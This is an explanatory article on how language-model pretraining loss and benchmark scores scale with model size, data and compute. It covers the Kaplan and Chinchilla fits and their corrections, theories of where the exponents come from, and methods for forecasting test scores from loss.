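# How AI performance on hard tasks scales with model size, training compute and context length

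## What a scaling exponent is

A scaling exponent describes how fast a measure of AI performance changes as developers multiply an input, such as model size, the computing power used for training, or the amount of text the model takes in at once. With an exponent of 1, doubling the input doubles the measure. With an exponent of 0.5, the input has to grow fourfold to double the measure. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured these exponents for the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They found that prediction error fell smoothly as model size, data and computing power grew, with exponents between 0.05 and 0.1.

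People often take these small exponents to mean that progress must be slow and expensive, and that a shortage of computing power limits it most. Whether that follows depends on how a steady fall in prediction error affects scores on difficult tests, whether longer inputs help, whether a new model design can change the exponent or only shift the curve, and how much of recent progress came from more computing power.

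### The quantities involved

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. The 16 billion words in the dataset of Kaplan and colleagues came to 23 billion tokens. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and "model size" means the number of parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

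Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense transformer, meaning a model of the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, there is a handy shortcut. Each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the model. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

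training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides recent figures for the formula. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, so the formula uses 49 billion. With 33 trillion training tokens, the result is about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fifty times as much. The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This omission hardly mattered for Kaplan and colleagues, whose models read 1,024 tokens at a time, but it can matter a good deal for a model that reads a million.

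Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text held out of its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI developers should adopt it as a common metric. OpenAI published losses for 13 models with that essay. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), they were all measured on one fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. Keeping the text fixed is essential for comparing models because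 some text is easier to predict.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. Loss and benchmark scores measure different things. The curve that converts one into the other is called the link function, and it has its own complications.

The training window is the longest token sequence that a model sees at once during training, and the prompt length is the number of tokens that someone gives it in use. Developers do most of their training on short sequences, even for models that end up with a very long window. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of pretraining text, models process over 95% of pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or less. DeepSeek began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 16,000, 64,000 and a million. Prompts now reach similar lengths. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's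 announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes results on prompts of between 512,000 and a million tokens. So a model can accept a million-token prompt even though nearly all its training used sequences less than a hundredth as long.

### Exponent and coefficient

A power law is a relation of the form y = A·x^k, where k is the exponent and A the coefficient. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A + k·log x, which is a straight line when log y is plotted against log x. Papers on scaling therefore often use log-log plots, graphs on which equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by the same factor (for example, with marks at 1, 10 and 100). The exponent is the slope of the line, and the coefficient sets its height.

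k is negative for a quantity that falls with scale, such as loss. Most authors drop the minus sign, so "an exponent of 0.05" means that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. They also usually apply the exponent only to the loss above a floor that scaling can't remove, though Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor.

The difference between an exponent and a coefficient is easiest to see by comparing two improvements to the same training method. On a plot of error against compute, with compute measured in multiples of some starting amount, the old method's error starts at 1 and falls with exponent 0.05.

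The first improvement lowers the coefficient to 0.8 and leaves the exponent unchanged. Its line runs parallel to the old one, with 20% lower error at every point. The horizontal gap between the lines is also constant, so the old method needs about 87 times as much compute to match the new one, whether the training run is small or large. This ratio is called the compute multiplier. It is so large because the lines are nearly flat, so even a modest drop in error takes a large increase in compute.

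The second improvement changes the slope. Suppose its error starts at 1.5, 50% higher than the old method's, but falls with exponent 0.10. Its line on the graph is steeper, starting above the old one and crossing it at about 3,300 times the starting compute. Beyond that point, its advantage and its compute multiplier both keep growing. A laboratory that compared the two methods only in small experiments would have dropped the one with lower error at large scale.

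Coefficients from one study are hard to apply to another. Kaplan and colleagues' coefficients depend on how the text was cut into tokens, and the paper says that they "do not have a fundamental meaning". Exponents transfer better, though not perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, calls a scaling law a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. The 2020 fits span eight orders of magnitude in compute, but the largest model in them had 1.5 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the total in DeepSeek's larger model, so using those fits to estimate today's returns is an extrapolation.

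### What small exponents cost

If a quantity falls with exponent k, multiplying the input by m multiplies the quantity by m^(−k). Halving the quantity takes 2^(1/k) times the input. The table shows this for the exponents Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, parameters and data, and for an exponent of 1/6 as a comparison.

| Exponent | Cut from 2× the input | Cut from 10× | Cut from 100× | Input needed to halve the quantity |
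|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 (compute) | 3% | 11% | 21% | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.076 (parameters) | 5% | 16% | 30% | about 9,100× |
| 0.095 (data) | 6% | 20% | 35% | about 1,500× |
| 1/6 (comparison) | 11% | 32% | 54% | 64× |

One doubling at exponent 1/6 has the same effect as a tenfold increase at 0.05. The difference is largest in the last column, because the exponent there is in the denominator of a power. With an exponent about three times as large, halving takes a 64-fold increase instead of a millionfold one.

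These multiples also translate into time. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A factor of 64 takes two and a half years, and a factor of a million more than eight and a half. (This counts compute alone. Better methods and data would come on top.)

An 11% cut in loss from ten times the compute can be a substantial improvement, because loss is an average over single tokens and small differences per token compound over a passage. If a model's loss falls by 11% from 2, the typical probability it gives the right token rises only from 13.5% to about 17%, but the probability it gives a whole passage of 100 tokens becomes about 3.6 billion times as high. Whether anyone would notice the improvement depends on the task and can't be determined from the exponent alone.

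### Three different things called "sub-linear"

A gain is sub-linear when the measure grows less than proportionally to the input, so doubling the input less than doubles the measure. The term fits measures that rise, such as a test score. Kaplan and colleagues describe data requirements as sub-linear because training data should grow as model size to the power 0.74, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data.

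In arguments about AI progress, people use the word for at least three kinds of curve, which diverge widely as compute keeps growing. In the invented example below, each curve starts at 10 and reaches 20 after the first tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Power law, exponent 0.3 | Ten points per tenfold increase | Flattening towards a ceiling of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10× | 20 | 20 | 20 |
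| 100× | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| 1,000× | 79 | 40 | 31 |
| 10,000× | 158 | 50 | 34 |

The power law doubles with every tenfold increase in compute and never levels off. A percentage score can't behave like this for long, but a measure with no upper limit can, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The middle column shows logarithmic growth, in which each further point requires multiplying compute by the same factor. It makes a straight line on a graph where only the compute axis is logarithmic, and people sometimes mistake it for a power law because papers plot both against compute on a logarithmic axis. In the last column, the distance to the ceiling shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so each gain is smaller than the one before.

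The first two rows alone are not enough to tell the three apart. This is a problem in practice because evaluations of large models often cover only a narrow range of compute.

Performance that is sub-linear in compute can still rise quickly over time if compute grows quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, the power law in the table grows exponentially, by 62% a year. The logarithmic curve gains a steady seven points a year, and only the flattening curve slows down.

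Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives a real example of flattening, though it varies the number of attempts rather than training compute. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. The best single run at the time solved 29% of them. Repeated attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once, but each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before, and the curve seemed to be heading for a cap below 50%. More attempts by the same model could not get past such a cap, but a better model might.

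### Why "hard" needs a date

In scaling studies, a benchmark is hard if the models being studied fail most of its items, so the label depends on which models are studied and when. FrontierMath's most difficult section, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, some of which can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the record as of October 2025 was held by GPT-5 Pro, which solved six of the 48 problems used for testing, or 13%. Eleven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI.

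The two scores are not strictly comparable. A revision in June 2026 corrected twelve of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so some of the failures in 2025 were probably due to errors in the problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 test problems, with solutions. Neither the revision nor OpenAI's involvement accounts for much of the rise. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised set.

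## How pretraining loss falls with size, data and compute

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues measured their exponents by training transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They isolated the effect of each input by making sure the others didn't limit performance. When they varied model size, for instance, they trained nearly to convergence on the full dataset. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss.

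"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. In its fits, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so ten times the compute called for a model about five times as large but only about twice the data. The large models of the next two years followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

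Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a poor use of compute. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for several different lengths and found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss at each. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so size and data should grow at about the same rate.

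To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better on nearly every other test they ran.

The formula from the third method is now the standard description of pretraining loss:

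L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

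These values were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of about 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got α = 0.35, β = 0.37 and a floor of 1.82. Hoffmann's team then confirmed that their values were off mainly because they had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of adding them up, and their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer. The early stop also explained why the original paper reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that it would have needed some 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the inaccuracy, inflating the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

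The correction made the formula more consistent with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. For a model of that size, the original formula implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio they used.

### The compute-optimal exponent

The formula has separate exponents for size and data, and the exponent for compute follows from them. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute C. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing a larger model leaves fewer training tokens, D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives

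L − E = A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The sum is lowest where a small percentage change in N moves the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which happens when

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Writing D in terms of C and N again and solving for N gives the best model size, and the best amount of data follows from it:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Along this path the two loss terms stay in a fixed ratio, so their sum falls at the same rate as either one. Raising the expression for N to the power −α gives

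L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The original Chinchilla values give a compute exponent of 0.155, and the corrected values give 0.178. If α and β are both 1/3, it is 1/6. In that case, the best use of 64 times the compute is a model with eight times the parameters trained on eight times the tokens. The cube root of eight is two, so the size and data terms of the loss each halve. The compute exponent is half as large as the size and data exponents because the extra compute is split between a larger model and more data.

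### Why published exponents disagree

An exponent of 1/6 looks much better than Kaplan's 0.05 for compute, but it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, while the 0.05 applies to the whole loss. If the part above the floor falls with exponent γ, the slope of the whole loss on a log-log plot is

γ × (L − E)/L

When 30% of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 1/6 gives a slope of 0.05. As models improve, the reducible share shrinks and the slope flattens.

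Chinchilla itself shows how far this can go. With the corrected values, the size and data terms for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens come to about 0.08 each, on top of a floor of 1.82. Only about 8% of the loss is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut that part by a third but the whole loss by less than 3%, compared with 11% if the 2020 power law continued to hold. So the law with the larger exponent predicts slower progress in total loss at this scale. (Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves had to flatten eventually, because natural language is never fully predictable, but they saw no sign of it in their range.)

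The missing floor is one of several differences that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) uses to explain the gap. Kaplan and colleagues had also left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers that the network can process. These are a negligible share of a large model, but they make up half of a model with around 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes, left out the embeddings and fitted a power law without a floor. This gave a compute exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Kaplan's figure was 0.057 before a correction for batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) and 0.050 after it, so these choices account for most of the gap.

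The same simulation gave a model-size exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. To check this, Pearce and Song trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Tuning also affects the result. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the parameters, and developers normally reduce it during training. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that Kaplan had distorted the comparison by using one schedule for runs of every length, because a run judged partway through a long schedule looks worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, the schedule made little difference, with exponents between 0.46 and 0.49. Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of the best one for each, moved the exponent to 0.58. According to Pearce and Song's summary,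 Porian and colleagues, who reran Kaplan's study at larger scale in 2024, also attributed most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan had counted. They attributed smaller shares to incomplete tuning and to a warm-up period that was too long for small models.

Even with careful counting and tuning, the floor is hard to estimate, and the fitted exponent depends on it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted the losses of six models from the openly released Pythia family with and without a floor, and the two exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. The paper also fitted a separate data exponent for each model size in the Chinchilla runs. Most of these fell between 0.3 and 0.6, so the single β in the standard formula is an average over a fairly wide range.

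The form of the equation matters as well. The Chinchilla formula adds the size and data terms together, so the benefit of more data doesn't depend on how large the model is. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k,

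L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. On their own set of training runs k came out at 0.31, and the average error in predicting three much larger runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The best split of compute satisfies the same condition as before, so the compute exponent becomes k·αβ/(α+β). The table compares the fits. In the last row, the size and data exponents include the factor k.

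| Fit | Floor | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, most of the same runs | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.178 |
| Videau and colleagues, standard formula | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Videau and colleagues, with k | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

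The last two rows come from the same training runs. The fit with the lower floor has more loss left to remove, but its smaller exponent means that loss falls more slowly, so the two curves look similar within the measured range. Videau and colleagues warn against relying much on the fitted floor, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well.

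Small experiments make the loss floor even harder to estimate. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares independent fits, each to 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, and finds that they agree well near the data but give very different estimates of the floor. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), when several sets of constants fit the data equally well, the fitting algorithm determines which set is selected. A fitted curve can therefore accurately predict the loss of a training run ten times larger and still give a poor estimate of the floor.

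### Power laws from the data

The traditional explanation for why loss follows a power law is that language is full of power laws. For example, a few words are very common, and there is a long tail of rare ones. Michaud and colleagues built this idea into their quantization model in 2023. In this model, a network learns many separate skills, and how often each one is useful follows a heavy-tailed distribution (summarised in Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026, *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*). The network learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly.

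The exponent comes from adding up the loss from skills the model has not yet learned. Suppose the skill ranked j in importance accounts for an amount of loss proportional to j^(−4/3), and the model has learned the first k. The remaining loss is the sum over all later skills, which is roughly proportional to k^(−1/3), so learning eight times as many skills halves it. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) gives the general version, in which importance falls as j^(−b), the number of skills learned in order of importance grows as the resource to the power ρ, and the remaining loss falls with exponent ρ(b−1).

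Here b depends on the data and ρ on the learner. Wang also shows that the order of learning matters. A learner that misses an early skill but learns many later ones can do better than the formula suggests. With b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent can range from 0.15 to 0.40. So even if power laws in the data are the cause, measuring the data might not be enough to predict the exponent.

Enoch and Dohmatob solved a simpler case exactly. Their model predicts each word from the previous word alone, and must represent the whole vocabulary through a layer of limited width. The resulting error depends on how quickly word frequencies fall with rank, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. However, this toy model has none of the layers or attention of a transformer.

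### Liu and Gore's fixed exponents

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, June 2026) argues instead that the exponents of today's language models come from general features of how transformers work, and that the data and design details mostly change the coefficients. It identifies three sources of loss above the floor.

The first is incomplete training. A transformer gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, the model can approach that certainty only by pushing the scores ever further apart, and the training signal weakens as it gets closer. Liu and Gore argue that this makes the loss from incomplete training fall as training time to the power −1/3, with time measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. At that exponent, the rate of improvement is proportional to the fourth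 power of the remaining loss, so progress is 16 times slower once that loss has halved.

The exponent for training time also applies to data, because each step of normal pretraining uses new text. If the learning rate and batch size stay the same, twice the tokens means twice the training time. Liu and Gore conclude that pretraining may be limited more by the number of steps than by the amount of unique text, so reusing good data could keep lowering the loss.

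Limited width is the second source. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token, and models have to represent far more concepts than that. They do this by giving concepts overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, and the overlaps cause errors. If the directions are random, the average squared overlap is 1/m, where m is the width. In Liu and Gore's account, the loss from these errors also falls as 1/m.

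The third is limited depth. Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers of a language model make similar small corrections to the same running estimate. If the errors of different layers are partly independent, they average out, and the squared error of an average of ℓ independent estimates falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead formed one smooth transformation, the error would fall much faster, as 1/ℓ³, but the measurements fit averaging better.

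Putting these together gives

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where L₀ is the floor. The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ. In the best-shaped models width and depth grow in proportion, so the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, and a loss that falls as 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). With 1/3 for size and 1/3 for data, the compute exponent is 1/6.

Liu and Gore tested this on three sets of models. In the Pythia family, which has eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, they tracked the loss at 13 points during training. When they fitted the time exponent freely, it was between 0.31 and 0.37 for the four models they checked, which is good support for the softmax mechanism. The evidence on width and depth is much weaker, because they fitted three constants to the final losses of six models.

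The reconstructed Chinchilla runs are a better test because they cover more model shapes. When Liu and Gore fitted the exponents freely, they got 0.34 for data, 0.87 for width and 0.97 for depth, compared with predictions of 0.33, 1 and 1. The width exponent is about two standard errors too low, and the depth exponent has a wide margin of error (±0.20). When they fixed the compute exponent at 1/6, their curve fit seven compute-optimal points almost perfectly, but a smooth curve with an adjustable floor could fit seven such points with other exponents too.

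Liu and Gore fitted the Farseer runs, 404 models from a 2025 study of scaling laws, and got exponents of 0.30 for size and 0.35 for data. Width and depth always grew together in these models, so the runs can't be used to separate their effects. Liu and Gore first removed the 80 runs with the highest loss, arguing that the theory applies only to well-trained models. That is reasonable, but they chose the cutoff that gave the smallest fitting errors, which tends to favour runs that agree with the formula. Videau and colleagues fitted the standard formula to a different selection of Farseer runs and got 0.27 for size and 0.24 for data, which gives a compute exponent of about 0.13. Including their factor k lowers it to about 0.07, less than half of 1/6.

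The exponent of 1/3 for training time looks fairly well supported. The exponent of 1/6 for compute is plausible but depends on how one fits the loss floor. The theory explains why such different model families have data exponents near 1/3, which would otherwise be something of a coincidence.

### A test on random graphs

If power laws in the data cause power laws in the loss, a model trained on data without them should have a loss that doesn't follow a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this in January 2026. They built a network of about 8,000 points and 53,000 randomly placed links, and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each link with equal probability. Nothing in these sequences follows a power law. They trained two-layer transformers on the sequences to predict the next point.

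The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves, the main alternative considered, had average squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data. Networks whose points did have a power-law distribution of links gave similar results. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not, and Liu and Gore cite the study in support of their position.

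The exponents themselves give Liu and Gore less support. Barkeshli and colleagues trained the same kind of two-layer model on increasingly realistic text. The size exponent was 0.98 on the simplest text, in which each word depends only on the one before. It fell to 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer and to 0.50 on text generated by a two-layer one. The data exponent changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.46. These models grew only in width, so Liu and Gore's formula doesn't predict a size exponent of 1/3 for them. But if the data affected only the coefficients, the size exponent should have stayed the same.

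Liu and Gore could reply that their softmax mechanism needs text in which the next token is often nearly certain. On the random network, each point has about 13 equally likely successors, so even a perfect model is right only about one time in 13. They accept that exponents can depend on the data when the data is less predictable or training is at an early stage. They think the theory in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), which predicts data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, applies to those cases. The experiments fit this reply reasonably well, since most of the change in the size exponent came at the unrealistic end of the range of data, and the exponent was still about 0.5 on real web text.

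Barkeshli and colleagues also found that, on real web text, two-layer models had a size exponent of about 0.35 with the usual training setup but about 0.5 with one that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the model's width. The runs also differed in batch size and in the length of the text, and the researchers call the finding preliminary. If it holds for larger models, some of the exponents that both theories try to explain depend partly on how researchers set up the training.

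## From pretraining loss to benchmark scores

All the exponents so far describe loss. To turn loss into a test score, most researchers use a sigmoid, an S-shaped link function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which a model scores 50%, and k controls how steep the curve is. The S shape makes sense because a weak model can only guess and a strong one can't score above 100%, so the curve has to be flat at both ends.

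### One loss curve, several trends

Suppose that loss starts at 3 and falls as a power of compute with exponent 0.05, which is an 11% drop for each tenfold increase. Suppose also that k is 8, L₀ is 2.1 and random guessing scores zero.

| Compute | Loss | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 0.07% | |
| 10× | 2.67 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9.4% | 8.4 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 45.2% | 35.8 |
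| 10,000× | 1.89 | 84.0% | 38.7 |
| 100,000× | 1.69 | 96.5% | 12.5 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 99.2% | 2.7 |

The loss falls by the same proportion in every row, but a researcher who tested only the first two models would conclude that scale hardly helps on this benchmark. One who tested only the next three would report a breakthrough, and one who tested only the last two would report diminishing returns.

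The slope of the sigmoid explains the difference. A small drop in loss raises a score s by k × s × (1 − s) times the drop, so the gain is largest when s is 50%. At a score of 1%, the same drop produces about one twenty-fifth of that gain.

For the same reason, a task's scaling exponent depends on the measure chosen. In the example, the exponent for loss is 0.05 throughout. Calculated between neighbouring rows, the exponent for the score falls from 1.13 at the top of the table to 0.01 at the bottom, while the exponent for the failure rate (the share of items the model gets wrong) rises from 0.004 to about 0.6.

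The example also leaves out the irreducible loss. If the loss could never fall below 2.2, the score would level off at 31% however much compute the developer used, even though the benchmark itself allows higher scores.

### Forecasting through the loss

Forecasters have to choose which loss to use. Pretraining loss is convenient, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that it tracks capability well across model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the training data stay the same.

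When the data differ, the comparison can reverse. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering benchmark called CoQA. When they measured loss on text from C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did. (Training after pretraining can also give models with equal loss very different scores.)

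One way around this is to measure loss on the benchmark itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a "task loss", the negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They wanted to forecast scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks for two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

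They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models. These came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal amount of data. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models. The forecast then had two steps:

1. Fit the Chinchilla formula to the ladder's task losses and use it to predict the task loss of the target model.
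2. Fit a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 snapshots saved while the ladder models trained, and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

The forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, both forecasts were within two points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, without using loss as an intermediate step, gave an average error of over 30 points.

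The link function can shrink or magnify an error in the predicted loss. For the larger target, the CommonsenseQA forecast was off by 18.5% for task loss but only 4.7% for accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a 9.4% error in task loss became a 17.5% error in accuracy.

Question format matters too. Bhagia and colleagues had the model rate each answer option separately and counted the one with the lowest loss as its choice. If the prompt instead lists all the options and the model has to reply with a letter, the ability to answer appears only at several billion parameters. So the same questions can have two quite different link functions, and a ladder of small models is much less informative about the one for lettered answers.

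The method still works well on newer models of modest size. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a separate loss curve and sigmoid for each of 17 tasks and combined them to forecast an overall score. It forecast 0.384 for a model that was trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and left out of all the fits, and the model scored 0.387.

### Forecasting the score directly

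At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method is needlessly inaccurate because errors in the first step feed into the second. They go straight from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On a test with four options, for example, guessing gets 25% right, so an accuracy of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.2.

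This formula also gives an S-shaped curve, with only two constants to fit. If α is about 0.3, ten times the compute halves −log Q. Halving a number's logarithm is the same as taking the number's square root, so a score of 0.01% would rise to 1%, then 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula in 130 experiments on 12 benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives the average errors in their comparison with the two-step method.

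| Method | Relative error | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.96% | 1.5 |
| Two steps, with a sigmoid | 6.35% | 4.7 |
| Two steps, with a straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 |

The paper's results for the direct method are weaker on individual benchmarks, where the average relative error is 4.7%. The error reaches 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.4% on LBPP, a coding benchmark.

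Predicting accuracy directly worked well here but failed badly for Bhagia and colleagues, whose forecasts reached much further, to targets with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Those targets were also trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, whereas Krajewski and colleagues' main formula assumes a fixed ratio of 20. Their extended formula, which covers other ratios by using separate terms for model size and data, had a relative error of 6.4% on held-out runs. The direct method looks better for short extrapolations at a fixed ratio, but it is still unclear which method is better for long ones.

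The formula extends to repeated attempts. On HumanEval, another coding benchmark, the negative log of the share of problems solved at least once falls as a power law in the number of attempts. The exponent is larger for models trained with more compute, so those models benefit more from additional attempts.

A bigger limitation is that the direct method needs models that already score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs less than five points above guessing because the results were too noisy. On a hard benchmark, that could rule out every small model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to get around this by adding hints to the questions, at eleven levels, so that small models get some right. It then fits a single curve relating scores to compute and hint level, and uses it to predict the largest models' scores without hints.

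### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If these jumps are real, researchers can't predict them from small models.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. One of its examples was addition. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. A model with a 50% chance of getting each digit right will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The model improves steadily, but its score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The paper found that metrics giving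 partial credit showed gradual progress.

The same arithmetic suggests why Krajewski and colleagues' formula might work, although they don't offer a mechanism. If an answer has n tokens and mistakes are independent, −log Q is n times the average loss per token. If that loss falls as a power law towards zero, −log Q falls with the same exponent. This explanation applies only to tasks that require an exact answer, so it doesn't cover multiple choice.

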